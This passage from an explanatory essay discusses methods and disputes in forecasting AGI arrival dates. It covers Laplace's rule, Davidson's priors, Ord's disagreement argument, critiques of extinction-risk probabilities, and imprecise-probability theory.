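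The other is the scale of the effort. Tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, with tens of billions of dollars, are looking for ways to make progress, and they will try other methods if the present ones stall. This argument seems stronger. In effect, one item on Muehlhauser's list, the Sputnik-like race, has happened, which removes a doubt he was right to have in 2013.

Together these might well amount to a factor of four. But MIRI also says that no observation or theory rules out large language models ceasing to improve while researchers struggle to make progress. If so, 20% for everything after 2045 looks a little low. The statement's claim about early dates, that two or five years would be no surprise, is easier to defend.

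### Knowing nothing does not choose a distribution

Muehlhauser's limits leave countless distributions standing. It would be convenient if ignorance itself picked one of them, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that seems to do so. Treat each year of AI research as a trial that succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability *p*. Before the first trial, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures and no success,

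P(success in the next year) = 1 / (*n* + 2)

The chance of failing next year is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failing in the one after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. In the product of these fractions almost everything cancels, which leaves

P(no success in the next *m* years) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing strong AI. The chance that strong AI arrives in the next year is then 1/72, or 1.4%. Within ten years it is 1 − 71/81, about 12%, and within thirty years 1 − 71/101, about 30%. The median is 71 years away, in 2097, and the 80% interval runs from about 8 years to about 640. This extremely broad distribution is based only on the 70 years without success.

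But someone equally ignorant could start counting in another year.

| Start of the count | Reason for choosing it | Next year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin to describe reasoning as a system of symbols | 0.3% | 3% | 7% | 2403 |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 1.2% | 11% | 27% | 2108 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 1.4% | 12% | 30% | 2097 |
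| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 3.6% | 27% | 53% | 2053 |

All four starting dates are defensible, and the chance of strong AI within thirty years ranges from 7% to 53% depending on which is used. Choosing between them requires an opinion about when serious attempts began, which is itself a small amount of knowledge about AI.

The unit of counting matters even more. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success reaches 50% once the number of trials has roughly doubled. Counting calendar years from 1956, that takes another 71 years. If each trial is instead a year of one researcher's work, and the total amount of work ever done doubles every ten years, it takes only ten. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made a similar point about counting qualified observers. If their number grows exponentially, the median date is one doubling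 away, which is much sooner. Years and researchers are both natural things to count, and someone ignorant of the date has no reason to prefer either.

### Adding a little information

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that its early estimates are too high. In 1956, with no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of strong AI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody who knew anything about ambitious research projects should have believed that. The later estimates are also too high, because they come from adding failures to the same starting point.

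Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, chose a more sensible starting point. He asked what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

His framework has four inputs. Two are already familiar, the starting date and the definition of a trial. Another is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first trial. The last, which he calls the number of virtual successes, sets how quickly failures drag the estimate down. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes is *v*, then after *n* failures

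P(success in the next trial) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the special case *N* = 2, *v* = 1. Davidson prefers *v* between 0.5 and 1. The result depends heavily on the first-trial probability and only a little on where *v* falls in that range. In the table, each calendar year since 1956 is one trial, and *v* = 1. One column gives Davidson's published probabilities of arrival by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The other two apply the same formula to 70 failures instead of 64.

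| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from 2020 | Within 10 years, seen from 2026 | Within 30 years, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

To pick a row, Davidson used reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, he listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he took 1/300 from it as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Notable mathematical conjectures give about 1/170, because an unsolved one has roughly that chance of being resolved each year.

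He also looked for upper limits. Developments that transform work and society are very rare, and he calculated that this keeps the probability below 1/130. He put another rough limit at 1/100, because if scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a high probability for each would imply a revolution every few years. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, centred on 1/300, but called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction.

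When Davidson counted each calendar year as a trial and set the chance of success in the first trial at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Counting researcher-years raised it to 8%, and counting growth in the computing power that developers use raised it to 15%, because both were growing so fast that a disproportionate share of the trials would fall in the coming years. He gave these three versions 30% of the weight each and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which produced a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He says he chose these weights by intuition. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

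A critic commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the framework, argues that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and that the method is useless. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but replies that the framework amounts to a distribution over how much total effort AGI will need, which anyone can judge directly. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his own model's.

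The reply answers the objection to the arithmetic, but the choice of inputs still determines the result. The framework is useful because it makes that choice explicit. For example, the decades of failure alone could not justify giving AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. To go that low, someone would need to have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

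The 8% also leaves out what AI systems have done so far, because Davidson intended it as a starting point before considering evidence of progress. To move from 8% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster has to judge that evidence more than eleven times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The Metaculus median of about 2033 implies giving the evidence at least that much weight. A reader who thinks the evidence is weaker than that should have a median later than 2036.

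### The argument from disagreement

Ord reaches a broad distribution by another route, one that needs no theory of how research succeeds. His argument, which Forethought published in March 2026, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very smart and well-informed people disagree about the date by decades.
2. None of them can be sure of seeing further than the rest.
3. Many of them hold broad distributions themselves.
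4. So one's own distribution should be broad.

Ord illustrates the disagreement by contrasting Amodei, who in January 2025 thought 2026 or 2027 most likely, with the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. People with long timelines have moved their estimates much earlier over the years in response to new evidence, but the two sides still disagree.

The claim that nobody can be sure their own forecast is better applies to peers, people equally well placed to judge. If two peers disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. A forecaster who allows only a narrow range of years gives almost no weight to the possibility that a peer who disagrees is nearer the truth. Ord adds that the experts come from different fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, so no single person is well placed to say whose are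 best.

To show that experts' own forecasts are broad, Ord mainly cites Kokotajlo, whom many people regard as a leading voice for short timelines. Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top human experts peaks in 2028, but its 80% interval runs past 2050. Ord divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. He also cites a 2023 collection of forecasts by Epoch AI in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's curve for superintelligence was even wider, with 168 years between its 10% and 90% points.

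This premise supports the others, but it also supports a broad distribution on its own. A reader who rejected the claims about peers and trusted Kokotajlo completely would still end up with an interval of more than twenty years.

Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) that the best single summary is "We don't know" rather than a year. His own forecast is more informative, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, about three times the chance given by Laplace's rule counting from 1956. It also gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will take more than a century to arrive.

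Ord means something different by "broad" than Muehlhauser meant by ignorance. Kokotajlo puts 76% of his probability before January 2037, which exceeds Muehlhauser's 2013 limit about twenty years before the thirty-year period ends. Ord's own forecast, if we interpolate between his median and the end of his interval, gives about two-thirds to the next thirty years and so would probably just stay within the limit. A forecaster can be fairly confident about the near future and still have a distribution with a tail that stretches for decades, and Kokotajlo is uncertain in this lopsided way.

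### What pooling does to the width

Ord suggests that a mixture of three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs would be a reasonable choice. The mixture's probability for 2035, for example, is the simple average of the three forecasts' probabilities for 2035. It suits someone who thinks one of the three forecasters may have the right picture but doesn't know which.

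An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the distribution's width. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean, and the variance is its square.

| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation (years) | Variance | Squared distance of mean from 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2030 | 6 | 36 | 49 |
| Middle | 2036 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Late | 2045 | 14 | 196 | 64 |
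| Average | 2037 | – | 110.7 | 38 |

The variance of the mixture is the average of the three variances plus the variance of the three means:

110.7 + 38 = 148.7

The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of about 12.2 years. That is twice the early forecaster's, somewhat more than the middle forecaster's, and less than the late forecaster's. Pooling therefore widens the forecast for everyone in this group except the late forecaster, who was already the least certain.

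About three-quarters of the pooled variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty and the rest from their disagreement. If all three had kept the same means but given standard deviations of 2 years, the pooled standard deviation would have been about 6.5 years. So the breadth of the forecasters' own distributions probably matters more to Ord's conclusion than their disagreement does, although the argument is named after the disagreement.

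Another way to combine the same three forecasts is to treat each as an independent measurement of the date, as if three people had timed the same race with stopwatches of different quality. The standard method weights each forecast by the inverse of its variance, and gives a mean of about 2033 with a standard deviation of about 5 years, smaller than that of any of the three. This would be correct if their errors were independent and each forecast had judged the size of its own error correctly. But the errors in timeline forecasts are far from independent, because so many of the forecasts draw on METR's graph.

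### Objections to a broad forecast

The experts may not be equally reliable. Some work inside AI companies and see systems months before the public does, and others have strong forecasting records. A reader with good reason to prefer one expert can give that person more weight, but this narrows the combined distribution less than one might expect. With 80% of the weight on the early forecaster and 10% on each of the others, the standard deviation is about 9 years, compared with 6 for the early forecaster alone. With 95% on the early forecaster, it is still about 7.

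It is also hard to know who deserves the extra weight. Short-run accuracy does not identify the best forecasters, as Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 showed. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists dismissing dissenting experts as a common mistake. That is fair when the dissenters have thought about the question, but it does not mean that every published opinion deserves equal weight.

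Shared errors are a more serious worry. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* observes that most people forming a view on AI risk tend to defer to others they respect, so twenty forecasts may reflect the independent judgement of only four or five people. Forecasters' opinions also move together. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were rocking his profession.

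If the shared error could go either way, the pooled distribution should be wider. Suppose all three invented forecasters rely on the same measurements, and a fault in these could shift every date by a typical 8 years. Adding 64 (8 squared) to the pooled variance raises the standard deviation from 12.2 to 14.6 years. If the direction of the error is known, widening does not correct it. MIRI's 2013 essay warned that surveys of conference participants over-represented enthusiasts for human-level AI, and that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish predictions at all. A pool with that bias should move later as well as widen. Academics who rarely use the newest systems might instead update too slowly, which would make their dates too late.

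One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said that these figures stayed close to a personal view formed without deferring to other experts. This is a sensible approach, because if everyone published forecasts that deferred to others, each forecaster would count the others' opinions again and again. Taking other experts into account made this person's distribution a bit wider, with a later median, but it also raised the probability of a very early date. People who pool forecasts should ask for each forecaster's personal view and do the averaging themselves.

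A broad distribution can also be a way to avoid thinking. Someone who has read nothing about AI can say "some time between 2027 and 2127" and will rarely look foolish. We can tell whether a forecaster has done any work from their reasons for the distribution's shape, but not from its width alone. Ord can give reasons for his late tail. AI keeps mastering what seemed to be the last benchmark, and there may be one more layer of ability to go or ten. Spending on computing can't keep growing at the recent rate. The biggest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and let the system try again. An AI that learned to run a café that way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord can also explain the early end, since AI might improve itself quickly if progress needs only many small adjustments.

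Such reasons also tell other people what should change the forecast. If AI began to improve rapidly at work that nobody can check automatically, Ord's late tail should shrink. A person who chose a century because it sounded modest has nothing comparable to revise. (Some go further and argue that when the evidence is this thin, even a broad distribution claims too much, and that one should state a set of probabilities instead.)

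The remaining objection, that a forecaster with better evidence should have a narrower distribution, is correct. It is consistent with Ord's conclusion, which is about what most of us should believe. If an engineer has watched an unreleased system do a year's worth of research unaided, it would be unreasonable for her to keep assigning a 10% chance to strong AI taking another century just because strangers disagree with her.

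It is hard to tell whether an engineer at an AI company who gives a narrow forecast has better evidence than other people or is reacting more strongly to the same evidence. Showing her evidence to informed people who expect a later date would help. If their forecasts move most of the way towards hers, she probably had evidence they lacked. If their forecasts stay the same, they disagree with her about what the evidence means, and she should discount her confidence in her interpretation as much as they should discount theirs. Much of the best evidence is confidential, so this test is often impossible, and outsiders then have to guess how much a company employee's narrow forecast rests on evidence they haven't seen.

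## Whether to give a probability at all

Even a very broad distribution assigns exact probabilities. Ord's gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and a reader could fairly ask why it isn't 1 in 10 or 1 in 3. Some critics think no answer would be good enough, at least when governments are going to act on the number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Much of their argument is about forecasting unprecedented events, so it may apply to strong AI too.

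### The argument about extinction

A probability needs evidence behind it. If two strangers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask to see their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, but a government that restricts people's freedom must give its reasons, because a liberal democracy should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, it would have to explain to everyone who benefits from open models why they should give them up.

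A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Past cases work well when the new case resembles them. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements, or with other forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence of whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

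A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are the best real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers AI. Estimates of the computing power AGI needs start from shaky assumptions about the brain, and even with a correct estimate, we would not know whether people would keep control.

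That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade each other about risks such as extinction by AI, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them put it above 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph.

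How a question is asked can affect the answer even more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey by the same institute in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. When the institute showed people examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

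### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is weak support for a probability of extinction by AI that the forecaster cannot explain. They think extinction is so different from an election that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that a record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

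In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both somehow know the true probabilities. F always states them. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. F is plainly the better forecaster, but the two behave differently only on the 1% of events whose true chance is below 1%. If G's floor is *ε*, F's average advantage per forecast under the logarithmic score is only about *ε*², while luck moves each score by far more. To be 95% sure that F comes out ahead, the number of forecasts from each must be on the order of

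*N* ≈ 1/*ε*⁴

With a floor of 0.01, that is a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which grades forecasts by their squared error, it is about 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one may have better luck with the events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a chance below 1%. A forecasting platform could conceivably collect that many. The data would then show who was good at forecasting ordinary rare events, but still might not show who was right about extinction.

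Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities because the estimates are too unreliable. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to the forecasts as research or to companies using them.

### How much carries over to dates

Forecasts of strong AI have more evidence behind them than forecasts of extinction. METR's time horizons and the growth of computing power are real trends, though they have limits. Few participants in the tournament on extinction changed their minds, but many forecasters have moved their dates for strong AI in response to this evidence.

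The disagreements are also smaller. Kokotajlo's older curve has 76% of its probability before January 2037, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a chance of about 20% by 2039. The two figures differ by a factor of about four, though the definitions also differ. Both imply that strong AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, so a government that wanted to know only that could use either forecast.

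A forecasting record can reveal errors of this size. Suppose two people forecast the same twenty unrelated events, each with a true chance of 10%. One says 10% every time and the other says 40%. Under the logarithmic score, the first person does better unless five or more of the events happen, which has about a 4% chance. So twenty questions would usually be enough to tell the two apart, compared with a hundred thousand in the easier version of the thought experiment. Telling forecasters apart becomes difficult again only when the chances are very small, such as when one person gives strong AI a 1 in 100 chance of arriving next year and another says 1 in 1,000.

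But strong AI can arrive only once, so the twenty questions would have to be about something else. Narayanan and Kapoor think milestones such as test scores and economic effects are easier to forecast, and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. It is doubtful that this skill extends to strong AI, since Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 did not show whose dates to trust.

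Choosing past cases is still a problem when forecasting dates, as the spread of Davidson's results showed. Defining the event is also a problem. By 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters had given a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. An easily checked definition may have little to do with the event governments care about.

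So the argument applies here in a weaker form. A probability for strong AI by 2035 can easily be wrong by a factor of three, and a government should not treat it like an insurer's estimate. But the evidence does rule out some probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not say about most estimates of extinction.

### The reply that refusing does not avoid a number

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She was a product manager at Metaculus and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, so her employers had a stake in the answer.

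She first argues that people who avoid numbers use words instead, which are worse. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "almost no chance", their answers varied widely. She is right, but numbers do not guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%.

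Hickman also argues that numbers show how people reason and what they believe about the world. She imagines a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. The worrier already expects such an attack, so it would raise her estimate only to 10.2%.

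The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent, though. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand, then the chance of extinction today is at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times what the skeptic claims. This probably helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the skeptic had said "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

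Her example of a useful forecast without a clear reference class is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was impressive, but invasions have many precedents, and the question resolved within weeks. The example shows that forecasters can do well without an obvious set of past cases when they have plenty of fresh evidence.

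A more general reply is that everyone who makes a decision uses a probability, whether or not they state it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and saves $10 billion if strong AI arrives by 2035, but nothing otherwise. On those figures alone, it is worth funding if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. An official who says the chance is unknowable and turns the programme down has acted as if the chance were below 10%.

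This is true, but the official's choice shows only which side of 10% she is acting on, not that she believes 4% or has any exact number in mind. Some choices don't reveal even that much. If the programme also saved $1.2 billion when strong AI did not arrive, it would be worth funding at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. A government can choose such policies without a forecast, but it needs one when a policy would pay off or lose money depending on whether strong AI arrives.

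If forecasts are unreliable, there is less reason to trust reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, then write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. One reader replied under the essay that if the estimates are so poor, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of this either. Hickman asks how much such restrictions would raise the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments can separate out "speculative" risks and give them lower priority.

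Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so high estimates of risk need more support than low ones. That is a reasonable rule for what governments may do, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. Similarly, an official who rejects every forecast of strong AI by 2035 as guesswork has no grounds for promising that it is decades away.

### A range of probabilities

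Some philosophers and statisticians would give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In their theory of imprecise probability, a person's belief is a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion and update it by Bayes' rule. The person believes whatever all the members agree on.

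In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case for such ranges. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each bet below pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
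| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, because they like to know the odds. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*, but preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. A person who gives blue a probability range from 0 to 2/3 can make both choices consistently by favouring bets whose chances are known.

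This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some experiments have found the pattern less common than people had thought, and those who show it may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. The evidence also shows only what people do, which might be a mistake.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a range of probabilities is "the proper response to unspecific evidence". If a coin has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, we have good reason to give heads a probability of 50%. If we know nothing about a coin, we might also say 50%, because we have no reason to favour either side. We would then be using the same number for both coins, though we have plenty of evidence about one and none about the other. Joyce would keep 50% for the tested coin and give the unknown one a range, perhaps from 0% to 100%.

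A defender of single numbers can reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes their probabilities. Under Laplace's rule, one more head moves the tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, but the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. Likewise, two people might both give strong AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, but one might be much readier to change her mind. Carr (2019) similarly argues that an exact probability, together with uncertainty about what one should believe, can replace a range.

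These replies show how a single number can express ignorance, but not which number to start with. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives the example of an urn of marbles whose colours are unknown. Black gets a probability of 1/2 if we treat "black" and "not black" as equally likely, but 1/11 if we treat the eleven basic colour words of English as equally likely. Forecasters of strong AI face the same problem when they decide whether to count years or researchers.

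A forecaster might therefore say that strong AI has a 10% to 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The committee member at 10% starts from how rarely fields of research reach such ambitious goals, and thinks performance on METR's tidy tasks is weak evidence about real work. The member at 50% expects time horizons to keep growing and AI to speed up its own development. The forecaster thinks the evidence rules out neither view. She can still say that the chance of arrival by 2035 is above 1 in 20 and no better than even, because every member agrees on that. But she can't say whether arrival by then is more likely than drawing a red marble from Ellsberg's urn, because the members disagree.

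This range is not an 80% interval. Each committee member has a distribution with its own 80% interval.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range. He imagines two bets on the same claim. Suppose the claim is that strong AI arrives by 2045, and someone gives it a 30% to 80% chance. She knows she will be offered bet A and then, right after, bet B. She cares only about the money, and nothing will change her opinion between the two offers.

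| Choice | Strong AI by 2045 | No strong AI by 2045 | Expected gain at 30% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | +7.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −2.5 | +10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is worth taking if your probability is below 60%, and B is worth taking if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability accepts at least one of them. But this person's committee disagrees about each bet, so it seems she may refuse both. She would then get nothing, when accepting both would have given her 5 for certain.

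These bets don't cause a problem for the narrower range of 10% to 50% by 2035, because every member of its committee would accept A, but bets with different stakes would. Suppose one bet loses 15 if strong AI arrives by 2035 and wins 10 if it doesn't, while the other wins 20 if it arrives by then and loses 5 if it doesn't. Together they also guarantee a gain of 5, and the committee disagrees about whether to accept each one. Elga points out that someone can construct such a pair for any range.

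He considers several ways out and rejects them all. One is for the person to bet as if her probability were 55%, the midpoint of her range. But if her evidence is too vague to determine an exact probability, it would be strange if it determined an exact price for a bet. Another is for her range to narrow to 60–80% when she refuses A, so that she then accepts B. But refusing A gives her no new evidence, so it shouldn't change her opinion.

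She could also keep her opinion but plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that someone who has refused A and someone who was never offered it face the same choice about B, with the same money at stake. If both care only about money, he sees no reason why only the first must accept B.

Several philosophers think Elga's argument does not rule out using a range. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, was among those who pointed out that some rules for choosing with a range forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. They also think the rule Chandler favours gives odd results in other decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that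 even if there were no good rule, that would be a problem about how to act and would not show that the beliefs were wrong.

The last reply seems right, but Elga's problem matters in practice because people want forecasts of strong AI mostly so that they can act on them. A foundation could easily make the mistake of turning down a project that pays off only if strong AI arrives by 2045, because it may well not arrive by then, and a month later turning down another that pays off only if it doesn't, because it may well arrive. Funding both would have guaranteed a gain. The foundation can avoid this without settling on a single probability, but only if it considers the two projects together.

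### Ranges that do not narrow

A range of probabilities should also change with the evidence, but the widest ranges do not. The table uses the odds form of Bayes' rule and assumes that all committee members agree on how strongly the evidence favours arrival by 2035.

| Range before | After evidence 4 times as likely if strong AI is coming by 2035 | After evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
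| 10–50% | 31–80% | 92–99% |
| 1–99% | 4–99.7% | 50–99.99% |
| 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

In the last row, the members at 0 and 100% never move, and other members always fill the range between them, so no evidence can narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The 10–50% range works much better because moderately strong evidence shifts it upwards, although it also gets slightly wider. It gets wider still if the members also disagree about the evidence. For example, if the member at 10% thinks a new METR result is irrelevant and the member at 50% thinks the result is four times as likely if strong AI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't, the range becomes 10–80%.

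A puzzle adapted from the philosopher Roger White shows how odd the widening can be. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that strong AI will arrive by 2035 at 10–50%. Someone who knows whether it will writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, the forecaster's probability of heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "it will arrive" on top. That side is heads only if strong AI will arrive by then, so her probability of heads is now also 10–50%. If the other answer had landed on top, it would be 50–90%. Either way, an exact probability turns into a range. Defenders of ranges reply that looking at the coin is informative for almost every member of the committee, although the members disagree about what it shows.

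Starting with a narrower range would be the obvious remedy for belief inertia, but Vallinder thinks it removes much of the advantage of a range over a single number. Joyce wants the committee to include everyone whose opinion is compatible with the evidence. When there is little evidence, almost every opinion is compatible with it, so nearly all of a person's beliefs start out too wide for new evidence to narrow. To exclude the extremes, she has to rely on her own judgement. She must then defend a lower limit of 10% rather than 5%, even though the purpose of using a range was to avoid choosing numbers that the evidence did not support. Still, the two limits will often lead to the same decision, so the choice may matter less in practice than it does for the theory.

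Ranges are harder to grade than single probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a single probability expects her best score when she states exactly what she believes. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a mathematical result by other researchers which shows that no scoring rule does the same for ranges. A forecaster who said 10–50% in 2026 will therefore be harder to hold to account in 2036, and wide ranges may appeal to people for that reason.

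### What a forecaster can say about strong AI

A forecaster who agrees with Elga should pick a number, such as a 30% chance of strong AI by 2035. She must then accept that strong AI by 2035 is slightly less likely than drawing a red marble from Ellsberg's urn, even if she finds the comparison absurdly exact. She can say separately how much evidence she has and what would change her mind.

A forecaster who agrees with Joyce can say 10–50% and leave the comparison with the marble open. She can tell a government that the chance is too high to ignore and that nobody should plan as if arrival were nearly certain. If a decision depends on whether the chance is above 30%, she has to say that the evidence does not settle that question, and the government must decide on other grounds.

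Anyone who applies Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to strong AI wouldn't give a government any probability. They could still forecast when AI will pass a particular test or take over a measurable share of some kind of work. They could also recommend policies that are worthwhile no matter when strong AI arrives, but they couldn't tell the government that it has plenty of time.

When forecasting dates, giving a probability and a range around it seems better than giving either alone. Other people can grade the probability and compare it with their own, and the range shows how far an informed person could move it without contradicting the evidence. A forecaster who says "about 30%, and I could not argue anyone out of 10% or 50%" has still made a claim that could score poorly, and she hasn't pretended to know more than she does.

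## Overconfidence in a date and what it costs

A forecaster who gives a probability with a range around it leaves plenty of room for error, but many public forecasts leave much less. In the psychology of judgement, overprecision means giving a narrower range than one's evidence supports.

A forecaster can expect an early date without being overprecise. Suppose an engineer and an economist have the same public evidence. The engineer thinks strong AI will probably come around 2029, but her 80% interval runs to 2055. The economist is sure it will come between 2055 and 2065. The engineer's date is about thirty years earlier, but the economist is the overprecise one because nothing in the evidence singles out that decade.

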